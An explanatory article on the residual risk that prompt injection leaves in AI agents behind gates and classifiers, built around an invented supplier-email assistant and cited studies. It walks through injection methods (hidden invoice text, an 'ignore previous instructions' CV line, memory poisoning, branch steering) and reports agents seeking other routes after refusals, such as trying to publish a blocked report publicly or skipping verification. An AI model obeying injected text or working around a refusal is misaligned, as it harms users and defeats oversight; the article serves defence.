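# Residual risk in AI systems after compensating controls

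## What residual risk and compensating controls are

Residual risk is the risk that remains after controls have reduced the chance or size of a harm. The idea comes from general risk management. It matters for AI systems because some of their weaknesses have no known fix, so the organisations that run them rely on compensating controls. These are safeguards that limit the harm from a weakness that cannot be removed or has not been removed yet. Such a control can make the worst outcome unlikely while the same weakness still causes lesser harms.

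Most of the evidence on this subject concerns one weakness, prompt injection. In this attack, someone places text in material an AI model will read, and the model follows the attacker's instructions instead of the user's.

### An assistant that handles supplier email

A language model takes in text and produces more text. Developers turn it into an agent, a model that can act as well as write, by connecting it to software tools. To use a tool, the model writes a tool call, which is a request in a fixed format that names an outside function and the values to pass to it. A call to send an email, for example, would include the address and the file to attach. Ordinary software around the model carries out the request.

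The company and figures in this example are invented. The company's purchasing department receives 1,000 emails a day from suppliers, 250 days a year. An assistant built on a language model reads each email, summarizes it for the staff and sets a priority that determines how soon a person looks at it. The assistant also makes 4,000 tool calls a day, or four per email, for tasks such as opening attachments, looking up orders and preparing payments. Over a year, it handles 250,000 emails and makes a million tool calls.

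Anyone can email this company, so a fraudster could send what looks like an ordinary invoice and hide a line of instructions in it, in white text on a white background, for the assistant to forward the latest contracts to an outside address and pay the invoice into a new account. The model receives the email together with the developer's instructions, and it may act on the hidden line as though the company had written it.

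The company has therefore put a gate between the model and the tools. A gate is a check outside the model that allows a tool call, refuses it or sends it to a person for review. This one refuses all email to external addresses and all payments to unregistered accounts, and it sends doubtful calls to staff. The forwarding and the payment are the blocked outcomes, which are the serious effects a control is meant to stop. If the gate works, both fail even when the hidden line has completely redirected the model. But the fraudster could also have asked for a summary that leaves out a price rise, or for a low priority on a complaint, and the gate has no rule against either. These are lower-impact effects, which are less severe than the blocked outcomes and still possible with the gate in place.

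### Residual, inherent and accepted risk

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes much of the vocabulary that security staff use. *Framing Risk* (2023), a chapter of NIST's AI framework, treats risk as a combination of how likely an event is and how bad its consequences would be. A control can reduce either the likelihood of the event or the severity of its consequences.

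NIST's online glossary lists three definitions of *residual risk*, taken from different publications. The first is the "portion of risk remaining after security measures have been applied". The second is almost the same but uses "controls/countermeasures" instead of "security measures". The third, which is broader, is "risk that remains after risk responses have been documented and performed".

The definitions differ in what counts as a response. *Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management (ERM)* (Quinn, Chua and colleagues, 2025), the current revision of the report behind the third definition, lists four: an organisation can accept a risk, transfer it, mitigate it or avoid it. Only mitigation necessarily involves a safeguard. The report's sample risk register includes the theft of a PC from a reception area, with a likelihood of 0.75 and an impact of 0.1, giving an exposure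 of 7.5 per cent. The response is to accept the risk, at no cost and with no action. All of that exposure is residual risk under the third definition, since the organisation has considered it and recorded a response, but it is hard to call it residual under the first two, because nobody has applied a safeguard. The definitions differ in a similar way over insurance, which the register uses against a natural disaster, because insurance shifts part of the loss to someone else without protecting anything.

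If an engineer installs a gate and tells nobody, it counts as a control under the first two definitions as soon as it works, but under the third only once someone has documented it. Requiring documentation makes sense in a large organisation, where a software update can remove an unrecorded safeguard without anyone noticing that the risk has gone back up. But the control-based sense is more useful for measuring what an AI system can still do wrong, because it ties the remaining risk to a safeguard that people can test.

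The starting point is inherent risk, which NIST's *Inherent Risk* entry describes as the risk to an entity when management has taken no direct or focused action to change its severity. Hardly any real system is in that state, so Quinn and colleagues mostly speak of "current risk", meaning risk that management has already partly dealt with. A workable definition of inherent risk is the risk without the controls under discussion. For the supplier-email assistant, that means the risk with the gate switched off but the spam filter and staff passwords still in place. The baseline has to be explicit, or readers cannot tell how much of the improvement comes from the gate.

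Residual risk exists whether or not anyone knows about it. It becomes accepted risk when the risk owner, who has the authority to accept it and answers for it, agrees to bear it. Quinn and colleagues distinguish actual residual risk, which remains after management has acted, from target residual risk, which is the amount the organisation would prefer to carry. If the actual risk is above the acceptable level, the risk owner should look for further controls or consider dropping the activity. Accepting a risk does not reduce it, so misleading summaries are just as misleading after the purchasing director signs a form saying they are tolerable.

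### Compensating controls and repairs

In formal security standards, a compensating control is a substitute for something the rules require. NIST's *compensating controls* entry covers controls that an organisation uses in place of those in NIST's baselines and that give "equivalent or comparable protection". The PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024), a rulebook for firms that handle card data, permits one only where a legitimate, documented technical or business constraint prevents a firm from meeting a requirement as written. Old systems that cannot take the required change are a common reason, according to the Council's *PCI DSS v4.0 Compensating Controls vs Customized Approach*. The substitute must match the intent and rigour of the original requirement, defend about as well, go beyond other existing requirements, and address any extra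 risk created by not meeting the original. An assessor reviews it every year.

The card standard is strict about what counts as defending equally well. A control compensates for a weakness only if it protects against the harm that the weakness allows. For example, the standard requires administrators' passwords to be encrypted in transit so that nobody can intercept and read them. A firm without that encryption cannot compensate with complex passwords or a lockout after repeated failed logins. Both are good practice, but neither protects against interception.

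In another of the standard's examples, a firm has a vulnerable network interface for which the vendor has not yet issued a security update. In the meantime, the firm can divide up its internal network, let only the necessary devices reach the interface, and monitor all traffic going to it. These measures don't repair the flaw, so an attacker who gets hold of a permitted device can still try to exploit it. Until an update removes the flaw, the firm depends on all three measures continuing to work. According to the standard, a given compensating control will not be effective in every environment.

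Quinn and colleagues use the term more loosely, for controls that "adjust for a weakness in another control", and the gate on the supplier-email assistant is a compensating control in this sense. It would pass the card industry's test for some harms and fail it for others. A gate that never errs protects the company against the forwarding of contracts about as well as a model immune to injection would. It offers no protection against a doctored summary, because the summary never passes through the gate.

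### Why the weakness may have no repair

Prompt injection has no equivalent of the vendor's update, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has warned that it may never have one. The centre published the case for this view in December 2025, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, wrote the post because many security professionals assume that prompt injection resembles an older problem they know how to fix.

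Programs query databases in a language called SQL. A carelessly built website takes the text a visitor enters in a form and pastes it into a line of SQL. If the visitor types a fragment of SQL instead of a name, the database runs it, and the visitor may be able to read or change everything stored there. Parameterised queries fix the root cause. The program gives the database a command with a blank in it and supplies the visitor's text separately as the value for the blank, so the database engine can never interpret that text as a command. These attacks, called SQL injection, peaked around 2010 and are now rare on websites after a decade of breaches and better default settings.

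A language model does not separate instructions from data. It predicts each token, a word or piece of a word, from all the tokens before it, so a developer's instruction and a supplier's email are both just earlier tokens. David C gives the example of a recruitment system told to score CVs, where a candidate hides a line telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the CV for interview. Developers can try to detect such lines, train models to prioritise genuine instructions, or mark which parts of the text are data. These measures make attacks harder, but according to David C, they all try to impose a distinction that the technology itself lacks. Filters that look for known phrases warrant caution because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways.

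The better comparison, David C argues, is with a "confused deputy", a program with high privileges that someone with lower privileges tricks into using them on their behalf. Programmers can usually fix a confused deputy. A language model is "inherently confusable", so the effort should go into reducing the likelihood and the impact of attacks, above all through safeguards outside the model that constrain what the system can do. The post also passes on a simple rule from a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. A supplier has no right to send the company's contracts to strangers, so an assistant reading that supplier's email should have none either. The gate in the example enforces part of this rule. (The post's further advice covers logging, and cases where the remaining risk makes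 a language model the wrong tool.)

### How much of this is proved

David C states as fact that current models enforce no security boundary between instructions and data inside a prompt. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) supports this, describing delimiters, role labels and written warnings as useful practice that creates no hard boundary. He expects this to continue, but with less certainty. He writes that prompt injection "may never be totally mitigated" and that there is "a good chance" it never will be, and he uses "I'd argue" to introduce the claim that models are inherently confusable. He drops the hedges only in his advice to security teams and risk owners, where he states that attacks "will remain a residual risk".

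There is a gap between the two claims, because a model with no built-in distinction might still learn one that works well in practice, or a later design might build one in. Researchers are trying both approaches. *ResumeShield* (2026), a benchmark for injection in CV screening, describes models fine-tuned to take instructions only from a reserved channel, and others that encode each passage's privilege level in the model's internal representation.

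Two mathematical results from 2026 settle part of the question. *The Defense Trilemma* (Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues, 2026) considers filters that rewrite a prompt before the model sees it. Each prompt has a danger score and counts as safe if its score is below a threshold. An ideal filter would leave safe prompts unchanged, treat similar prompts similarly (mathematically, be continuous), and bring every prompt below the threshold. No filter can do all three. Consider a series of safe prompts approaching a prompt exactly on the threshold. The filter changes none of the safe prompts, so by continuity it cannot change the one they approach, which therefore stays on the threshold. The proof, which has been checked by computer, assumes that the space of prompts is connected, or all in one piece. It guarantees only a borderline failure. A whole region of clearly unsafe prompts survives only if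 the danger score also rises near the threshold faster than the filter can pull it down. The theorem does not cover hard blocklists, better training, new architectures, output checks or human review.

Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, looked inside the model. It converts every token into a list of numbers by the same rule, whether the token came from the developer or from an attacker. Anyone trying to recover the source from those numbers, with both sources equally likely, makes errors at a rate of at least

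½ × (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, runs from 0 when the two kinds of text look identical to 1 when they never overlap. At a TV of 0.98 the best possible guess is still wrong one time in a hundred. Pant and colleagues add that finite training cannot cover the infinitely many ways of encoding the same content. They conclude that no mechanism inside the shared pipeline can guarantee that refusals and tool authorisations depend only on what the untrusted text means.

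For the model's deeper layers, this result relies on the assumption that trusted and untrusted text overlap, which a future training method might make false. The guarantee also concerns meaning. In its most cautious form, it rules out influence from disguises, such as odd characters or meaningless strings added to a request. An order in plain words is strictly a different case, although Pant and colleagues count indirect injection among the attacks they model. The theorem also exempts designs that enforce separation, including any in which an external mechanism, such as a gate, decides on tool calls, so it does not rule out a gate that stops every forbidden payment.

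So the NCSC's expectation is well founded for current kinds of models, but nobody has proved it for all possible models. Neither theorem gives a rate of successful attacks. If a defence is "not perfect", one attack in ten might succeed, or one in ten million, and a company needs to know which. Five measures, set out below for the invented company, give most of the answer. They can change independently. For example, reducing a gate's miss rate to zero would not change the influence rate.

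| Measure | Definition | In the supplier-email example |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | The share of test attacks that reach the attacker's stated goal | Test emails that get a contract sent out, where that was the goal |
| Influence rate | The share of test attacks that change the system's output, above its normal variation, without reaching the blocked outcome | Test emails that shift a summary or a priority by more than it varies between ordinary runs |
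| Miss rate | The share of harmful actions that a control lets through | Fraudulent payments that the gate allows, for instance because the fraudster's account is on the register |
| False block | A legitimate action that a control refuses | The first payment to a genuine supplier whose account is not yet on the register |
| Review rate | The share of tool calls that go to a person for approval | Each percentage point means 40 calls a day, or 10,000 a year |

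## Finding what a control leaves open

Finding what an attacker can still do with a control in place takes four steps: stating exactly what the control blocks, listing every route from untrusted input to an effect, marking the routes the control covers, and writing down what can still happen on the rest.

### Tracing the routes

The first step should be to describe what the control checks, without stating its purpose. A reader can easily tell from "The gate refuses any call to the email tool with a recipient outside the company" that the gate doesn't examine the text of the message, but can't tell this from "The gate prevents data theft."

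Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, shows why the wording matters. Its auto mode replaces most requests for the user's approval with a classifier, a second model that judges whether an action is safe. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) says that each tool call goes through the classifier. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic's engineering account of the same system, explains more precisely that most actions never reach it. File reads, text searches and edits inside the project folder run without being checked by the classifier, which judges the remaining actions, including operating-system commands, web requests and changes to files elsewhere. A reader who took the first description literally would mark edits to project files as covered when they are not.

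To list the routes an attacker could take, an assessor can use source-sink analysis, which OpenAI uses for ChatGPT and describes in *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026). A route connects a source, which is a way to influence the system, to a sink, which is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. The sources are everything the model reads that an outsider could have written, such as emails, attachments and web pages. For the sinks, the NCSC's interim advice of August 2026 offers a starting list. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, it tells organisations to examine an agent's prompts, tools, networks and accessible services for what could go wrong. OpenAI's examples of sinks are all actions, such as sending information to a third party or following a link. An inventory of residual risk should also include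 the people who read the output and the places where the system stores text, because both can pass on the effects of an attack.

Some influence is legitimate. For example, a supplier's email should affect what the assistant reports about delivery dates. *Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, 2026), a study from Amazon, defines content as an attack when it tries to influence a decision that its source has no authority to determine, whether or not it reads like an instruction. So a supplier may state its own prices but not decide how urgently the purchasing department treats a complaint. Zhang and colleagues classify a supplier's lie about its own stock as misinformation, which usually takes independent evidence to detect. It helps to note beside each route which decisions the source has the authority to determine.

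*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) compares gates with the reference monitor, a security idea from the 1970s. A reference monitor has to check every access, resist tampering and be small enough for people to verify. By that standard, a route should be marked as covered only if nothing can travel along it without being checked. Each part of a tool call also needs to be marked separately. An email has a recipient, a subject, a body and perhaps an attachment, and a gate that checks only the recipient leaves the other parts open.

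A route to harm stays on the list even when a control covers it, because the control can fail. The residual risk falls into five kinds: the control fails, a permitted output carries the harm, the agent tries another route after a refusal, a stored change takes effect later, or the control itself causes harm.

### The control fails

Any control that relies on judgement will sometimes let through what it is meant to stop. Anthropic tested its classifier on 52 real actions in which an agent had gone further than the user wanted, and it missed about nine of them, or 17 per cent. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 per cent. On 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out, the classifier missed 5.7 per cent.

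Part of this is a deliberate trade-off. The classifier starts with a fast filter that errs towards blocking. Alone, the filter missed only 6.6 per cent of the real actions, but it also blocked 8.5 per cent of ordinary tool calls. A slower second stage rechecks everything the filter flags, which reduces false blocks to 0.4 per cent but also lets some dangerous actions through. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user might have asked the agent to clean up a proposed code change without saying anything about overwriting the project's history.

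Gates with fixed rules depend on their data, as the supplier-email gate depends on its register of accounts. Other systems label each piece of text as trusted or untrusted, and Narisetty and colleagues point out that the label is wrong from the start if a user pastes in an attacker's text. One such system treats text as trusted if someone forgets to label it.

Fixed rules can still block many attacks. Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent, a gate that checks the tool and the values in each call against a written policy. It reduced the attack success rate from 25.8 to 4.2 per cent, averaged over three simulated applications. Progent uses a language model to update its policy, and an attack designed to fool that model did no better, succeeding 2.6 per cent of the time. But the researchers tried only one such attack, written by hand, and the agent ran on a model so weak that in one of the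 three applications no attack succeeded even without the gate.

### A permitted output carries the harm

Here the control works, but the harm comes through something it is supposed to allow. Zhang and colleagues built 90 test cases of this type, in which the attacker corrupts the task in progress instead of adding a new one. In one case, an agent has to settle a dispute over a damaged item. The platform's order record allows a refund of $899.99, but the buyer's evidence claims $1,074.99. The buyer can demand the higher sum outright, or submit evidence that cites a false policy, threatens a false consequence, says the system cannot process a lower amount, misinterprets the displayed figure, or states a false total as fact.

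Averaged over five models, attacks like these succeeded in 17.0 per cent of runs without a defence and 15.4 per cent with Progent. Zhang and colleagues then examined two of the models more closely, each behind two different gates. The gates stopped 11 of the agents' 173 harmful calls, all through checks on the values inside a call. Checks on the choice of tool stopped none, because an agent needs the refund tool to handle a refund dispute. None of the five models is among the strongest of late 2026, so the success rates may be out of date, but a better model would not change what the gates check.

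A filter that removes suspicious text before the agent reads it did better, but false statements about the current situation still succeeded 12.1 per cent of the time, compared with 2.4 per cent for direct demands. CaMeL, the strictest design in the comparison, tracks where every value came from and accepts amounts and recipients only from trusted sources. It cut attack success to 1.3 per cent, but with no attack it completed only 13.3 per cent of the tasks, against 95.3 per cent for the undefended agents. Zhang and colleagues wrote CaMeL's rules for these tasks themselves, and other rules might let it complete more of them.

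This problem is unavoidable in tasks that consist of acting on what an outsider wrote. Narisetty and colleagues give the example of an assistant that adds a meeting to the calendar when an email requests one. Paying an invoice is similar, since the amount has to come from the email. The usual safeguard is to ask the user for approval, but the attacker can then try to deceive the user. CaMeL's designers say they don't aim to prevent harm in plain text, such as a misleading summary.

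### The agent tries another route

A refusal stops one tool call, but the agent still has a task to finish. In August 2026 Anthropic described an internal incident in which an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive, then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. The classifier blocked the attempt, and the system asked the user what to do. There was no attacker, and the upload had failed because of an ordinary error. A control on the internal drive alone would not have stopped the agent from publishing the report. In a similar case from the engineering account, a software deployment failed a preliminary check and the agent tried again with an option that skips verification.

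Developers want some of this persistence. When the classifier refuses an action, Claude Code gives the agent the reason and tells it to look for a safer path without working around the block. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, the system escalates to the user. Similarly, when ChatGPT is about to send information from a conversation to a third party, OpenAI's system either asks the user to confirm or blocks the transfer and tells the agent to find another way. This keeps one mistaken refusal from ending the whole task, but it also prompts the agent to look for another route, which may have no check on it.

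Many retries repeat the refused call. *LEANGUARD* (2026) describes a system of formally verified rules for tool calls. In its tests, one small model made 271 blocked calls for 141 distinct actions. When the system explained its refusals, the same model made 144 blocked calls for 104 actions. Explanations also helped agents meet the missing requirement, for instance by getting the user's confirmation first. Across all the models, agents did this for 9.1 per cent of refused actions with explanations, up from 5.5 per cent without them.

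The other route may not involve a tool. *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) gave agents unanswerable questions and a search tool that refused to return results. Three models then declined to answer 83.7 per cent of the time on average, while Anthropic's Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 declined 3.2 per cent of the time and mostly answered anyway. An assistant cut off from a company's price list may therefore still quote a price. A practical check for each listed refusal is to identify which other tools, or which statements made without a tool, could serve the same end.

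### A stored change acts later

If an assistant keeps no memory between requests, whatever an attacker achieves ends with that request. *Utility Under Attack* (2026) explains how persistent memory removes this limit. Planted text that has no effect on arrival can still be stored and take effect when it is retrieved later, possibly by a different agent that shares the same store.

In *MemPoison*, Gao, Xia and colleagues (2026) ran 1,227 test cases on ten families of models and found that checking new records for consistency when they were saved substantially reduced direct attacks. It did not reliably stop records that looked harmless until the agent retrieved them together or a particular trigger came up. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026), which tested a single model, describes the same difficulty with planted entries that look like valid facts or policies and contain no command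 for a filter to find.

The second paper nevertheless recommends defending the point where the system writes to memory, partly by recording where each entry came from. The two findings are compatible because a record of origin requires no judgement about whether the text is dangerous, and the system can use it at retrieval to give less weight to material from outsiders. Warnings in the prompt are a weaker remedy. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) found that they reduced poisoning but did not protect every model or remain effective against attacks adapted to them.

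Ordinary files can preserve injected instructions, just as a memory feature can. Willison (2026), in *163 posts tagged “prompt-injection”*, describes Håkon Måløy's discovery that hidden instructions in a source document could make Microsoft's Copilot for Word alter the user's draft and copy the instructions into it. The new document could then affect the next one, even without the original. Supplier files, calendar entries and shared documents therefore belong on the list of sinks.

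### The control itself causes harm

Later in August 2026, *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (Willison, 2026) discussed a report by the security researcher Johann Rehberger on Claude Code's classifier. In a few test runs, the agent noticed that a malicious program was running and tried to shut it down. The classifier, which had allowed the program to start, blocked the clean-up command.

The classifier's design may explain this. According to Anthropic, it receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not tool results or the agent's explanations, so that injected text or a persuasive excuse can't sway its decision. But evidence that a program is malicious would normally be in the withheld material, and without it the classifier may be unable to distinguish an emergency shutdown from any other destructive command. An inventory should therefore list the protective actions that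 an agent or its users might need urgently, and whether the control would allow them.

More often the harm is unfinished work. *MENTOR* (2026) describes blocked agents that repeat the refused call, or try other forbidden ones, until they run out of permitted steps and the task fails. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, Progent lowered the share of tasks that agents completed when not under attack from 95.3 to 74.9 per cent. Controls that send calls to people for approval also use up staff time, and an attacker who can't get money out may still be able to fill the approval queue.

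### Six design patterns and their limits

Controls built into an agent's architecture also leave residual risk. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six patterns based on the principle that once a model has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any consequential action. Each pattern achieves this by restricting some of what the agent can do.

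In the action-selector pattern, the model translates a request into one of a fixed set of actions and receives no results back. A customer service chatbot, for example, might choose between a link to the last order and a link to the password settings. Because the model never reads the company's data, hostile text there can't steer it. The main drawback is that the chatbot will turn away reasonable requests that its designers did not foresee.

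Plan-then-execute lets the agent read outside data, but only after it has fixed its list of tool calls. Suppose a user asks the agent to send today's schedule to their boss. The agent commits to reading the calendar and then sending one email to the boss's address. Hostile text in a calendar entry cannot add an action to that plan, but it can rewrite the body of the email in any way the attacker likes. The pattern also does not protect against hostile text in the user's own request.

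The map-reduce pattern gives each document to a separate, isolated model, restricts what that model may answer, and combines the answers in a later step. When an agent is collecting invoices, each model returns only yes or no. A malicious file can still get itself counted as an invoice, but it has no influence over how the system treats the other files. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues add that the attacker could have achieved as much by supplying a real invoice. (A hostile résumé or product review can raise its own score in the same way.)

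The dual LLM pattern uses two models. A planning model uses tools but never reads untrusted text, which goes to a quarantined model that has no tools. The quarantined model returns its findings as a named variable, and ordinary software fills in the value when a tool runs. This lets the planning model send an email to "the address in the document" without seeing the address. Attackers can no longer give the planning model instructions, but they can still influence what the variable contains.

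Code-then-execute takes this further by having the planning model write a complete program, which software then runs on the untrusted data. Doe's email has the same weakness as before, because a model still formats the calendar text. CaMeL follows this pattern. Narisetty and colleagues report that its designers also demonstrated two side channels against it, through which a program's behaviour can leak private information. In one, the attacker triggers an error that reveals some of that information.

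Context minimization guards against hostile users. The system turns the user's request into a database query, then deletes the request before a model writes the answer. A customer who asks a car dealer's chatbot for a quote therefore cannot use the same message to talk it into a discount. But the query still comes from the user's words. If a chatbot answers questions from medicine leaflets, a user could manipulate the search to leave out contraindications.

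Later work found a further gap in plans that contain choices. An agent that operates a computer through its screen doesn't know in advance what a web page will show, so its plan needs branches for different cases. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) identified an attack called branch steering, in which false information on the page makes the agent take a branch that the plan allows and the attacker prefers. Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues built a benchmark of 101 tasks for this attack in *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026). Separating the models with the dual LLM pattern hardly helped, as attacks succeeded 89.5 per cent of the time against an agent that used it and 94.4 per cent against a standard agent.

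Zingrillo and colleagues' remedy, COBRA, sets which sites, operations and values each branch may use before the agent sees any page. It reduced attack success to zero and kept 97 per cent of the dual LLM agent's performance on tasks without attacks. However, the benchmark counts an attack as successful only if the harmful action breaks the limits in force at that point, so it would not count an attack that did harm within those limits.

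### An email assistant and an operating-system assistant

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues apply their patterns to ten applications, including an email and calendar assistant much like the one in the supplier-email example. Attackers may want to steal information, send messages in the user's name or hide important emails from the user.

The simplest design asks the user to confirm every consequential action. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues advise against exempting emails to coworkers, even though these seem relatively safe. With that exemption, confirmation would still keep data inside the organisation, but an attacker could have the assistant ask a coworker to approve a security-sensitive request or ignore an alert. The supplier-email gate has this gap because it refuses only email to external addresses. Even when every action needs confirmation, a careful user may miss confidential data that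 the assistant has encoded in invisible characters.

A fixed plan stops a hostile email from adding actions, but the email can still affect the recipients and contents of the planned messages. If the user asks for a reply to the attacker's email, hidden text in that email could make the assistant look up extra confidential information and put it in the reply. In the dual LLM design, the quarantined model writes the draft, so the draft may contain whatever the attacker wants, including new injections aimed at the user's coworkers.

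The operating-system assistant finds and sorts files on request. With full access to the command line, it might run any command that a malicious file contains. It could ask users to confirm commands, but many users cannot interpret them. Restricting it to a fixed menu of actions makes it safe from injected text in files, but removes most of the flexible searching that made a language model worth using.

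In the plan-then-execute version, the assistant commits to using only two commands, one that finds files and one that moves them. Injected text could still make it search for sensitive files and move them to a public network drive. Both commands are approved, but the plan doesn't restrict which files they act on or where the files go. The safest version uses an isolated model for each file and allows only fixed answers, such as a category. A malicious file can then affect only how it is sorted, though it may still end up in the wrong place. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend combining patterns, since no single one is likely to be enough for every threat.

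### The open routes in the supplier-email example

In the supplier-email example, the source on every route is an email or attachment from outside the company. The assistant also saves a note on each exchange in the supplier's file and rereads the file the next time that supplier writes.

Zhang and colleagues describe cases, including some with vendors who deal with a company's internal assistant, that help fill in the routes that don't involve theft. In these cases, outside parties try to raise the priority of their own requests, lower a rival's, obtain written commitments and gain access to information. In the table below, the gate fully checks only the values in the first two rows, which are the routes to the blocked outcomes. Most of the other rows lead to lower-impact effects.

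| Where the email can have an effect | Does the gate cover it? | What can still happen | Kind of remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| The recipient of an outgoing email | Yes, it refuses external addresses | A fault in the address check lets a contract out | The control fails |
| The account that receives a payment | Yes, it refuses unregistered accounts | The fraudster's account is already on the register | The control fails |
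| The amount of a payment to a registered supplier | Only if the call looks doubtful and goes to staff | The supplier receives more than the order allows | A permitted output carries the harm |
| The text of an email to a colleague | No | The message asks the colleague to register a new bank account | A permitted output carries the harm |
| The summary | No | The summary leaves out a price rise | A permitted output carries the harm |
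| The priority | No | A complaint waits for days, or the supplier's own request jumps the queue | A permitted output carries the harm |
| The agent's next step after the gate refuses an external address | No | The agent emails the contract to a colleague and asks them to forward it | The agent tries another route |
| The note in the supplier's file | No | A false note that this supplier's bank details need no checking affects a summary weeks later | A stored change acts later |
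| The gate's own refusals | Does not apply | The gate refuses an urgent warning to a supplier whose email account a criminal has taken over | The control itself causes harm |

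## Altered and incomplete summaries

The model can write a summary without a tool call, so the supplier-email gate cannot stop a hostile email from influencing what the purchasing staff read. The gate can still stop a forbidden payment after the model has read the email, because no money has moved yet.

Extending the gate to cover text would be difficult. The gate can check whether an account number is on the register, but no fixed rule can determine whether a three-sentence summary fairly represents a two-page email. A second model could compare the summary with the email, but it would have to read the same hostile text and could be manipulated by it too.

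Hostile text can mislead a model without containing an instruction. *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (Chen, Ren et al., 2026) distinguishes attacks that give a model orders from attacks on the evidence it relies on, such as fake reviews that agree with each other. Developers can train a model to ignore orders it finds on a web page, but not to ignore the evidence there, which it needs to answer the question.

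### How a summary can go wrong

A summary can contain a false statement even without an attacker. The OECD's *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks*, an entry in an online monitor of AI incidents, opens with an AI-generated summary that says over 50 companies had tried to manipulate AI assistants. But Microsoft (2026), which discovered the attempts, had counted about 50 prompts from 31 companies.

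An omission leaves out something the reader needed. The assistant might report a supplier's delivery date and order number correctly but omit a price rise further down the email.

A summary can also keep the facts but change the emphasis. *MEMORY Wins All* (2026) tested assistants that had processed biased web comments and stored them in memory. The assistants' later summaries of neutral emails leaned towards the same bias. GPT-5.5 resisted this better than the weaker GPT-5.4 mini when summarizing emails, but it was still susceptible when drafting them.

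Undue endorsement occurs when an assistant endorses a claim rather than just repeating it. An assistant can accurately report that a website praises a product. But if an attacker faked the praise and the assistant then recommends the product, the user receives the attacker's advertisement as the assistant's own advice.

Defences can also leave gaps in a summary. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a filter, itself a language model, that cuts suspected injections out of a tool's output and returns the rest in the original format. The filter puts its reasons in a separate field, so if the surrounding software passes on only the cleaned text, the assistant has no sign that anything is missing. A filter that cuts too much could remove a genuine notice of a price rise along with a hidden instruction, and the summary would omit the price rise even though the attack had failed.

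A refused tool call can have a similar effect. If the gate stops the assistant from opening an attachment, the assistant may summarize the email without it or guess at its contents. Similarly, some agents in *Search Engines Never Say No* answered questions after their search tool had refused to return results. Strict controls can make such gaps common. *AgentSentry* (2026) tested a defence that limits which tools an agent may use. With Qwen3-Max, the defence stopped every attack, but the agent completed only 6.2 per cent of its ordinary tasks.

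### Why omissions are hard to notice

An omission is harder for a reader to catch than a false statement, because there is no statement to doubt and look up. *COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) points out that a summary can leave out a decision, a quantity or a condition even when the source supports every sentence in it. In an example from *Remembered as Brief* (Cahyono, 2026), a user with an attached garage asks where to put a petrol generator to keep it out of the rain, and the assistant answers, "Under an eave or awning." A fact-checker would find nothing false in this answer, but it leaves out the warning about carbon monoxide.

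Automated checkers are worse at detecting missing facts than added or altered ones. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) used 500 pairs of medical notes, identical except for one error in one of the notes. A language model with access to the consultation transcript scored both notes, and the researchers measured how reliably it gave the flawed one the lower score, where 0.5 is chance. Across eight versions of the checker, the results ranged from 0.79 to 0.94 when the error was an added or altered fact, but only from 0.50 to 0.63 when a fact was missing.

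Omissions are common even without an attacker. *OmitEHR* (2026) describes them as the most common failure in AI summaries of patient records. In three audits of AI-written clinical notes that Fox and colleagues cite, omissions made up 54 to 86 per cent of all errors.

The evidence on human readers is weaker. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarizes an experiment in which 20 doctors reviewed AI drafts of replies to patients. Four of the 18 drafts contained errors, and the doctors missed two thirds of the faulty drafts on average, although 90 per cent of them considered the drafts trustworthy. According to Fox and colleagues, the doctors caught omissions about as often as other errors. So people may not share the checkers' weakness with omissions, but they missed most errors of both kinds. The doctors could also compare each draft with the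 patient's message, whereas a buyer who reads a summary instead of the email has nothing to compare it with.

### Endorsement by search agents

Chen and colleagues measured how often fake web pages could get a recommendation from a search agent, an AI system that searches the web and writes an answer from what it finds. They wrote 44 questions, split evenly among health, finance, law and consumer technology. For each question, they prepared a reference answer and chose a product, service or claim for the attacker to promote.

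The agents used a simulated search engine that returned saved results from real searches. In the attacks, fake pages replaced the first result or the first three. Each of 13 models answered every question once with clean results and once under each of six forms of attack, which made 308 cases per model and 4,004 in total. Further experiments brought the total to more than 6,000. Another model judged whether each answer recommended the attacker's choice, counting recommendations that came with caveats, such as advice to consult a professional. With clean results, no agent recommended the attacker's choice.

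Under attack, the models differed widely in how often they endorsed the attacker's choice. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never did, GPT-5.4-mini did in 0.8 per cent of cases, and Gemini 3 Flash did in 31.4 per cent. The average was 13.4 per cent. All of these models predate the summer of 2026, so the ranking may not hold for their successors.

The form of the attack mattered as much as the model. Text hidden in a page's code, or a misleading preview in the search results, succeeded in less than 3 per cent of cases on average. A single page that posed as an authoritative source succeeded in 14.2 per cent of cases, and three pages that seemed to agree independently succeeded in 24.8 per cent. The most successful attack, at 37.2 per cent, was a chain in which a review cited a fake authority and a forum post cited both.

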